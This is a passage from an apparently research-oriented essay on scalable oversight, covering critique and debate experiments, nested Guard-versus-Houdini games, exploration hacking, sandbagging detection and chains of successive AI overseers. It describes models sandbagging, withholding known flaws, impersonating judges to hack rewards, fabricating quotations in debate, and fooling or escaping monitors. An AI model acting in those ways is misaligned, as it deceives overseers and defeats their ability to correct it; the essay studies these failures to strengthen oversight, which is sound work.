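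Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately inserted and tried to disguise. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with the critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra flaws people reported with help were not just nit-picking they had accepted on trust. But people could do these tasks in ten minutes without help, and even with help they missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

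Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model points out every flaw it can detect. They compared its ability to generate answers, discriminate good answers from bad ones, and critique answers. The model wrote two answers to each question. In the discrimination test, it estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the critique test, it wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique. If discrimination picks better answers than critique does, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

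When judging summaries and a type of logic puzzle, the models detected some flaws that they did not mention, but there was no such gap for addition or reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because a model could have recognized the style of a writer whose summaries were often flawed without identifying what was wrong with a particular one. The models are now very old, but the question matters for every scheme in which a judge relies on a model's explanations, because a judge cannot act on a flaw that the model detects but never mentions.

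### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a judge decides which is right, and the winner gets the reward. If one copy defends the thousand-step proof and the other claims that step 612 fails, the judge only has to check step 612. Debate differs from iterated amplification, where independent copies answer the subquestions, because its answers come from opponents rewarded for winning.

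Debate requires a judge who can settle the last disputed point. It also assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for weaknesses. That assumption can fail if an argument is persuasive but too tangled for the judge to evaluate, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Theorists have designed versions of debate to reduce this problem.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple version of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup that had no critic, using a score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

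| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

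In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarized its claims without testing them. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique.

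Critics mainly helped judges reject wrong answers, and did not similarly reduce how often judges rejected right ones. A critic may therefore help the research team more by showing what is wrong with the adequate plan than by revealing the strengths of the best one. That could be enough here, because if the critic pointed out that the adequate plan would leave the main question open, and the team could confirm this, the team would no longer give the two plans the same score.

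### Debate as training

A judge that does well on fixed answers may do worse once a model starts training on its verdicts, because the model can learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself.

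With no critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there for many more training steps. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a team without correct answers to compare against would not know when to stop training.

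Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. A single critique no longer kept it reliable, but when the solver could also reply to the critic, the judge's accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. This is some evidence that a longer exchange can make up for a weaker judge. The arguments themselves were less encouraging, because critics invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and solvers did the same.

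In another experiment, the researchers made the solver underperform deliberately by telling it to give wrong answers. Reinforcement learning restored its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, and the critic again kept the judge reliable for longer. But an instruction is a weaker motive than a goal of the model's own, and the solver didn't try to resist training. It sometimes even wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

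The critic needed restrictions too. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think training with debate will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

They also found a gap between knowing and explaining, much like the one in the 2022 critique experiments. When they gave the critic the correct verdicts during training, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn from. If the research team's judge behaves the same way, a stronger model trying to explain why its best plan is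 best might also fail.

### People and models as judges

Human judges seem to benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single model that argued for one answer did not help.

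Of the two AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Both started at about 85%, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

The researchers also formed panels of three to seven judges. For people, a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. For AI judges, no method of combining opinions significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When similar AI judges discussed a question, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. This is a bad sign for panels made of copies of one trusted model. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

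How a debater argues may sway even human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers also kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average may overstate what an ordinary debater would achieve. But training a debater on human verdicts selects for tricks in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever has swayed the judge.

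### A critic that stays silent

In these experiments, the critics had no reason to hide flaws. A stronger model working against its developers could write critiques that sound careful but leave out the serious problems. Rewarding useful critiques has no effect if the model never writes one, which is a form of exploration hacking. If two copies compete, each loses reward by staying silent, but if both avoid the same critiques, training never rewards those critiques.

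The team could use the trusted model as the critic. But in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognizing right answers. A trusted critic working with a trusted judge would have to get that advantage from extra time or better tools. Even then, some flaws might be visible only to the stronger model, which is Christiano's problem of informed oversight again.

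In its notes on exploration hacking, Redwood Research proposes training critics aggressively on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. For example, a team could remove the comparison group from a sound research plan, which would make its result meaningless, and reward the critic for pointing this out. Because the team knows about the flaw, it can tell when the critic fails to mention it. It can also write the missing critique itself and train the critic to imitate it. In a debate, the team could insert flaws into the other debater's argument as well as into the plan.

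This gives the critic a reason to report any flaw that a human might know about, but it may not work for flaws that no human would have found. Reporting such a flaw would be very useful, since people might understand it immediately once someone pointed it out, but the team can't insert a flaw that none of its members can think of. If the critic is confident that it can recognize these flaws, it can stay silent about them and report everything else.

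Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, hopes that the critic will sometimes misjudge which flaws humans can find. It might fail to report a flaw that a person inserted, mistaking it for one that no human could find. Training it to report that flaw might make it less likely to withhold others of the same kind, including some that humans really can't find. This is the cascade from the previous section, and nobody has shown that it happens with critics. The critic could instead learn to report only flaws that look inserted, since flaws that people insert may have something in common.

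The team also needs to adapt the exercise to its original problem, because the adequate plan may contain no mistakes. The team could take the plan of a project known to have succeeded, rewrite it without the decisive idea, and reward the critic for saying what is missing. Like inserting flaws, this method covers only ideas people already have.

### Research plans are harder to divide

The thousand-step proof was easy to divide because each step had a definite answer and the answers combined by a fixed rule. To compare the best plan with the adequate one, the group could ask whether the code for each experiment will run, whether anyone has already done the work, and whether the result would distinguish between the two most likely causes of the failure. Copies with tools could search the literature and run a small pilot. But the group would also have to ask how likely it is that the best plan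 is aimed at the real cause, and that is nearly as hard as the original question. If the best plan turns out to be riskier and the adequate one more certain to produce a result, someone has to decide how much the risk and the certainty should count.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, the choice between two designs for a city's transport system. They split it into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then split those further, for example into how often trains would be late and what comparable projects had cost. They acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgements, and hope the model will learn these along with everything else. Splitting a question may also lead back to the same question. Saunders and colleagues note that asking how to solve climate change can raise complex economic questions, which can depend on predictions about climate change.

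Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this a general objection to using such schemes for alignment research. Existing schemes assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask. But one subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about whether the next AI system is scheming. Experts would still disagree about that, and the soundness of the whole assessment could depend on the answer.

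Their other objection is about combining the answers. They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system is not scheming. Together, the papers make a strong case if they are independent. But they may all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the system is as likely to be scheming as not before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system is safe and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results from a scheming system have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers will be reassuring whatever the system is like.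 The probability of ten reassuring results from a scheming system is then

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the system is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. A group that overlooked the shared theory would underestimate the danger roughly ninety-fold, even if it had read every paper correctly.

Papers can share errors because the same model wrote them, their reviewers have the same biases, or the field uses the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to spot, but others appear only when several papers are considered together. Asking an AI system to pick the few papers that matter most simplifies the calculation, but it makes the result depend on that system's choice.

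A group of entirely trustworthy copies would face the same problems, because the argument already assumes that the AI researchers are doing their best and the judges are honest.

### What defenders of decomposition can answer

Bowkis and colleagues grant that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if the parts aren't easy. They say it is an open question how often this is true of alignment research. Experts did poorly when they ranked research ideas in a few minutes, but this is little evidence of how a group would do if it split the comparison into parts and spent days on each, although nobody has shown that such a group would do better.

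Another argument for decomposition is that a company can often do work that no single employee could do or even understand, although its members split problems imperfectly and disagree about how to weigh the parts. Christiano and colleagues cite this as support for their main assumption. The argument is weaker for research judgement than for engineering, because a whole field can share a mistake, as physicists did with the aether.

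The difficulty with correlated evidence depends on how much evidence must be combined. An overall safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers, but a choice between two research plans may depend on a handful of considerations. For the larger cases, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system condense a body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. Developers would score the condensed version by how well another AI system could use it to predict the conclusions of the original papers. They also suggest testing directly whether AI systems can accurately forecast events that depend on one another. Finally, they propose trying these schemes on finished research projects, whose outcomes are already known, that are too recent for the AI system to have seen in training.

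Training on scores is also less sensitive than a safety assessment to some shared mistakes. In the idealized formula from earlier, only the difference between two plans' scores affects their odds, so a mistake that makes the group overrate both plans equally cancels out. A shared mistake does harm when the two plans rest on different assumptions and it favors only one of them.

The difference can also be small. Suppose the group scores each plan from 0 to 1 on ten subquestions and averages the results. The best and adequate plans tie on nine, including every question the group cannot really judge, and the best plan wins the tenth by a full point, so its average is 0.1 higher. With the penalty b set at 0.015, that is just enough for training to make the best plan as common as the adequate one, from starting odds of 699 to 1 against it. But if the group gets the tenth subquestion backwards,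 the same training makes the best plan about 700 times rarer relative to the adequate one.

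## Do the gains build up over repeated rounds?

The trusted team may see only a little more than any one member can. Supporters of these schemes hope this is enough, because the model trained in one round can join the team that supervises the next model. After enough rounds, the team might recognize work that it could not have judged at the start.

### One full round

Suppose the research team has many copies of a trusted model and wants good research plans from a stronger model that it does not yet trust. A round has four steps:

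1. The people and the copies score the stronger model's plans together. Where they can write good plans themselves, they also supply demonstrations.
2. The developers train the stronger model on those scores and demonstrations.
3. The team vets the result. It tests whether the model is working against its developers, and whether it judges plans better than the old copies do, using plans whose outcomes are already known.
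4. If the model passes, copies of it join the team, and the team starts on a still stronger model.

The second round starts higher only if the new member lets the team tell apart plans that it previously had to score alike. A more capable model won't necessarily do this. It may have learned to write better code in the first round without getting better at judging research plans. Or it may have better judgement but not use it for the team. If it held back its best plan because an adequate one scored just as well, its training gave it no reason to use everything it knows when scoring the next model's plans. Vetting is supposed to catch this, but the team can only test the model's judgement on plans whose quality it can establish, so vetting has the same weakness as the scoring.

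The new judge also has to see the work itself. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges never have finer information than earlier ones. If the old copies summarize a plan and leave out the detail that makes it excellent, a smarter judge who reads only the summary cannot recover that detail. The team can avoid this by giving the new judge the full plan and the means to run experiments.

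Even then, the next model may improve faster than the team. If the team's judgement rises by 10 points in a round and the next model's best work rises by 20, the recognition gap widens although the team has improved.

### Growing sets of checkable tasks

Carlsmith describes how the process could work when it goes well. Let S be the set of tasks that people can check without AI help. If the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis holds for S, developers can use models for those tasks, and people assisted by those models can check a larger set, S+. Developers can then train models on S+, which help people check S++, and so on.

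For the research team, S might include whether the code for an experiment runs. Once models can easily write and run that code, the team may be able to check whether a small version of the experiment gives the predicted result, which would put that question in S+. Models good at designing small experiments might then help the team check whether a full plan targets the right cause.

Each set may not be much larger than the last, and the sequence may never reach research plans. If a model holds back on a task in S that the team needed for checking others, those other tasks never enter S+. Carlsmith notes that developers may find it hard to identify such exceptions in advance.

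### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in both of these calculations are invented. In the first, an overseer starts with 100 points of judgement. The first round of assistance adds 10 points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The overseer reaches 110, then 115, then 117.5, and after five rounds about 119.4. The total never passes

100 + 10/(1 − 0.5) = 120

If it takes 150 points to recognize the model's best plan, no number of rounds will be enough.

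The overseer can improve much further if the gains shrink more slowly. When each gain is r times the last, the ceiling is 100 + 10/(1 − r), so the overseer can pass 150 only if r is above 0.8. If every round adds 10 points, the overseer reaches 150 in five rounds. The first round adds 10 points in all these cases, so the team can't tell from it which case it is in. Christiano and colleagues were right that ten copies performing 10% better than one would provide a useful training signal, but the long-run result depends on how the second and third gains compare with the first.

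The second calculation concerns reliability. Call a round sound if the model that joins the team really is trustworthy and really does improve the team's judgement. If each round is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that ten rounds are all sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If each round has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that ten rounds in a row all succeed is about 0.90. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses a similar repeated risk, that of permanently losing control of AI, as a half-life, the number of rounds after which the chance of having avoided failure falls to half. With a 5% chance of failure each round, the half-life is 13 or 14 rounds. With a 1% chance, it is 69 rounds.

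Smaller gains per round raise the risk of failure, because the team needs more rounds to reach the same level. Even at a steady 10 points per round, going from 100 to 200 takes ten rounds. If each round has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only 60%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for chains in which each model works on the previous one's output, and calls it a coarse upper bound on the chain's vulnerability. Later models can partly make up for earlier errors. Related models also tend to share biases, with a less obvious effect. Suppose all ten rounds rest on one premise that is 95% likely to be true, and nothing else can go wrong. The chain then has a 0.95 probability of being sound, compared with 0.60 if the rounds were independent. But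 if the premise is false, all ten rounds fail together, and no later round can reveal the error.

### Nested oversight in four games

Engels and colleagues tried to replace invented numbers with measured ones. They studied nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They treated each step as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, who tries to get past it. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

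The researchers had 14 language models play both roles in four games and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They then fitted curves for how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often a chain with the best step size would succeed against a model 400 points above the first Guard.

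| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping during five simulated months | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so its much higher figure is not directly comparable with the others. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

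The model also shows when smaller steps help. Suppose that both roles gain one point of skill for every point of general ability, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and that the target is 1,000 points above the first Guard. A single step then has a 3% chance of success. With five steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance, and the chance that all five succeed is 25%. With twenty steps of 50 points, each has an 88% chance, but the chance that all twenty succeed drops to 8%.

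Small steps help here because the Guard starts with an advantage over an equally capable opponent. When the Houdini has the advantage instead, Engels and colleagues find that one step is best. In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so the best number of steps rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, where Houdinis gained more, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for wider gaps. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their backdoors were not harder to spot.

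The success rates are a weak guide to real training. The 14 models, which date from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted curves beyond the data. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers prompted them to. The researchers played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that steps are independent, and they never trained a model or let one join the next team. The chain of intermediate chess models described earlier did include training, but the student models had no reason to resist.

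The games also measure whether an overseer can stop an opponent, not whether it can get the opponent's best work. A Guard that caught every backdoor could still accept an adequate research plan from a model that could have written an excellent one.

### Do new members see what the old ones miss?

Whether the gains shrink depends partly on how much successive models' mistakes overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made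 them.

They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. This is a small-scale version of the recognition gap, and adding a new judge narrows it only on questions that the new judge gets right and the old team got wrong.

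*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. In one test, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The researchers then trained strong models on weak models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the weak models.

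These findings suggest that later rounds could bring smaller gains. If each generation's mistakes overlap more with those of the generation before, a new judge adds less to the team, and a student learns less from a new teacher. Neither group of researchers tested this over successive rounds, and they worked mostly with questions that have known answers. Still, a developer could already choose some team members because they make different mistakes, even if they are slightly less accurate.

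### Could one discovery lead to others?

The calculations so far concern the overseer, but the gains might also build up in the model being trained. This could happen through the cascade Redwood Research describes, in which reinforcing one withheld behaviour makes others more likely to appear.

How far this goes depends on how many further behaviours each discovery brings out. Suppose each one brings out an average of 0.5 more. Ten initial discoveries then lead to about 20 in total before the process stops, as the gains did in the first calculation. If each discovery brings out more than one other on average, the process can continue until there is little left to find.

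An ensemble of different models could start a cascade. The developers give all the models the same tasks and train each one on the best attempt that any of them made. If one model withholds a method and another uses it, training pushes both towards the method. To prevent this, all the models would have to agree on exactly what to withhold. If one slipped and training made the others withhold less, they would all have to settle on a new boundary at the same time. Redwood Research thinks this coordination could be very hard to sustain.

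If there are 20 useful methods and a model has a 90% chance of successfully hiding each one, it has a 12% chance of hiding them all. The chance that five models acting independently would all hide every method is about one in 38,000. But models that resemble each other may hide and reveal the same methods, so five copies of one model would offer little more protection than one. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues studied honest mistakes, not deliberate withholding, but their results are a reason to doubt that models from different companies would be independent.

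Someone also has to identify the best attempt, so an ensemble can start a cascade only with work that the team recognizes. The hope is that the effect then spreads to work the team can't recognize. Greenblatt thinks that combining an ensemble with some well-chosen human demonstrations might make it hard for models to withhold even behaviours well beyond human ability.

However, he reads the password experiments as "some evidence against a rapid exploration cascade", because reinforcement learning took more attempts than a rapid cascade should take. He leaves open whether cascades happen at all. He suggests testing this by building models that understand their situation and reliably avoid one type of action, then training them on a few examples of that action to see how they change.

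A slow cascade could still be useful if it continued over many rounds. But it would need a steady supply of recognizable successes, and the extra rounds would give the models more chances to learn a narrower lesson, such as to stop withholding work only when it is of a kind developers have already found.

### Handing the work to successive AIs

As the models on the team improve, the people on it contribute less. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) that human safety researchers should prepare for AI agents to replace them, rather than try to solve the problem of superhuman AI themselves. One of his strategies is to have an AI system build and check a more capable successor, which then does the same.

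He argues that handing over is safer than keeping people in charge if the agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. Part of behaving safely is making sure that one continues to do so, he reasons, so agents that do this at least as well as people would at one step should also do so at the next. The argument requires that the agents not share too many weaknesses. If they were all copies of one model, a single bad idea could change the whole population, and nobody would be left to object. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that this requirement is hard to meet.

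Clymer imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher doing three months of work. Several copies together build and check a simulation of six months of work, which leads to one of twelve months and eventually to one of many decades. Each simulation has to go only slightly beyond what its builders could test. Twelve doublings would extend the simulated work from three months to about a thousand years. If each doubling independently had a 0.95 probability of being sound, the probability that all twelve were sound would be 0.54.

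Clymer doesn't accept that errors have to add up in this way. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small nudge. In the same way, he suggests, the agents would notice what has gone wrong and repair it. A varied population of simulations might break in different ways and fix each other. He says he does not know whether the analogy holds in practice.

Whether errors build up depends heavily on whether the agents can see them. Suppose each generation adds one unit of error and corrects half of what it inherits. The total never passes two units. Now suppose that a fifth of the new error is invisible to every generation. The visible error levels off at 1.6 units, but the invisible error grows by 0.2 units each time and reaches ten units after fifty generations. These numbers are also invented, but they show why correcting most errors is not enough over a long sequence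 if all the agents miss the same kind of error.

In the discussion of Clymer's post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that wants an AI to tell it when its forecasts are groundless, but can train the AI only on its own material and judgements. When the foundation holds essay contests about its mistakes, its judges always give the prize to someone reassuring. Clymer agreed that training a model to say what people want to hear would fail, and offered the sequence of small steps as his answer.

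Another commenter objected that some work has to happen in order. Ten people with three months each cannot always do what one person can do in six, and they lose information when they pass notes to one another. The commenter added that combining safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole, and that the organization Ought had tried roughly this division of labour without success. Clymer conceded that his example was probably very inefficient and said he chose it because it was simple to discuss. He expects people to train the first smarter-than-human agents mainly on generated tasks with known answers, with a little scalable oversight at the end. Someone pointed out in reply that this works only if good performance on checkable tasks carries over to alignment arguments, which are harder to check. So the small steps still depend on favourable generalization.

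Everyone in this exchange treated scheming by the early models as a serious problem. Clymer says preventing it is most of what people need to do, because later models can protect the process only if the early ones want to protect it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a sequence could fail even if no model schemes. In the plan they examine, Agent N works with people to estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. An undetected error in one assessment can therefore affect the next. At some point, the agents will also design the measures that their research is meant to improve, and a flaw in such a measure will affect all later work that relies on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that failures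 can persist across successors, and recommends independent reviews and records of where evidence came from.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to do this, because developers may discover that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a misaligned system. The argument is strongest for the vetting step, where the team decides whether to trust a model, and weaker for ordinary research plans. A team that accepts a merely adequate plan loses time, but it can use the project's outcome to improve its judgement of the next one, as long as projects finish quickly enough and the team learns something about the plans it did not choose.

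Redwood Research describes a "Basin of Good Deference", a condition in which the gains would sustain themselves. AIs are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that their successors are more so, so the first AIs would not have to be perfect. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how easy it would be to reach. Staying in it also takes work beyond making AIs more capable, and this extra work could be negligible or ten times as much as the capability work.

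Redwood Research puts the chance that AIs given a good start would manage the risks at perhaps over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. The estimate excludes scheming, which the essay mostly treats as a separate problem. A good start requires AIs that already do well on open-ended work whose quality people cannot effectively check.

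## How could anyone tell that the best work was still missing?

The research team wants to know how far its training fell short, meaning how much better the best plan the model could write is than the plans it hands in. The team cannot measure this directly, because it either never receives the best plan or scores it the same as the others. It therefore has to practise on tasks where someone else can supply the answer, or look for indirect signs of underperformance.

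### Borrowing a better judge

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for an expert to grade and hard for anyone else. Non-experts supervise a model with whatever help the method under test allows, and experts who took no part grade the result. In Carlsmith's version, developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists who know little string theory try to reproduce those results with the model's help. Carlsmith is unsure how far such help can go, and thinks a giant team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new string theory even if they split the job into many parts.

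Finished research can also provide the answers if it is too recent for the model to have seen in training. Few finished projects are recent enough for a new model, so Bowkis and colleagues propose also using weaker models whose training data ends earlier. They would also give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and compare how it continues the work with how people would. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for forecasting, using events that happened after the training data ends.

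*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined expert grading with unpublished research. The study took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other about detecting when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

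The two agents did all the engineering, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, despite encouragement to use it.

The grades cannot show whether an agent that stops early with money left could have done better, even if it seems to be holding back. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their collaborators disagreed about whether the agent failed because of poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed at one of the questions in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew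 that an AI had written the work.

The experiment also shows that a test of whether an overseer can recognize excellent work has to include some excellent work. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, which is encouraging. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

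### A worked example

Suppose the team trains three copies of one model to write research plans in a field where it can hire experts. It trains the first copy on scores the team gives unaided, and the second on scores the team gives with help from copies of a trusted model. It fine-tunes the third on plans written by the experts. The experts then give 100 plans from each copy a grade out of 10, without knowing which copy wrote which plan.

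| What the copy learned from | Average expert grade |
|---|---|
| The team's own scores | 5.0 |
| The team's scores with help | 5.6 |
| The experts' plans | 8.0 |

The share of the gap closed is

(5.6 − 5.0) / (8.0 − 5.0) = 0.20

This is the performance gap recovered from the weak-to-strong experiments, except that the copy trained on the team's scores replaces the weak teacher. The help closed a fifth of the gap, but this estimate is imprecise. If the grades within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% margin of error on the 0.6-point gain is about 0.55. Even if the team knew the 3-point gap exactly, the true share could be from about 2% to 38%.

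A low share could have several causes. The team may still be unable to recognize good plans, even with help. Or the team may be able to recognize them, but the model never wrote any during training, because such plans were rare or because the model avoided them. The training may also have been too short. Finally, the experts' plans may have taught the third copy something new, in which case part of the gap was not a hidden ability.

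To narrow this down further, the team could take pairs of plans that the experts graded very differently and, with its usual help, try to pick the better one in each pair. If it is right 52% of the time, the help has barely improved its judgement. If it is right 95% of the time, the more likely problem is that the model seldom wrote good plans during training, though the team still wouldn't know whether the model avoided them on purpose.

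A high share doesn't prove success either, because the ceiling may be too low, as it was in the earlier maths experiment. If the model could write plans worth 9.5, a method that reached 8.0 would close 100% of the measured gap but only two-thirds of the real one.

### A larger model that does worse

In its notes on exploration hacking, Redwood Research suggests comparing models of different sizes. If performance on a task rises with size and then falls, the largest model may be sandbagging, especially if it has a reason to fail the task. For example, if three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a test and the next larger model scores 52, developers should investigate. They could also check whether the largest model does unusually badly on one task compared with similar ones.

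Sometimes, though, a smaller model really is better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several models at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Llama-3.1-8B won or drew 97% of its games, surprisingly good compared with much larger models. To anyone who expected performance to rise smoothly with size, the larger models would have looked as if they were sandbagging.

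The tic-tac-toe games were part of a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless they received a password. A blue team had to identify those two. One of the honest models was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked larger. The blue team expected more from a model that looked that large and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

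The same comparison can miss a real sandbagger. The red team had trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate the 8-billion-parameter one, including its mistakes. Before the blue team had permission to train the models, it gave this one only a 25% chance of sandbagging and declared it the only model fit to deploy. A trend also can't reveal sandbagging when every model in the series holds back to a similar degree, because the curve through their scores would still be smooth.

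### Changing the label on the task

Redwood Research also suggests changing details that shouldn't affect how well a model does. It would be a reason for concern if a model performed much worse on a project described as safety research than on the same project described as capabilities research. Developers can run this test without estimating how well the model ought to do, because they only compare its performance across versions of the same task.

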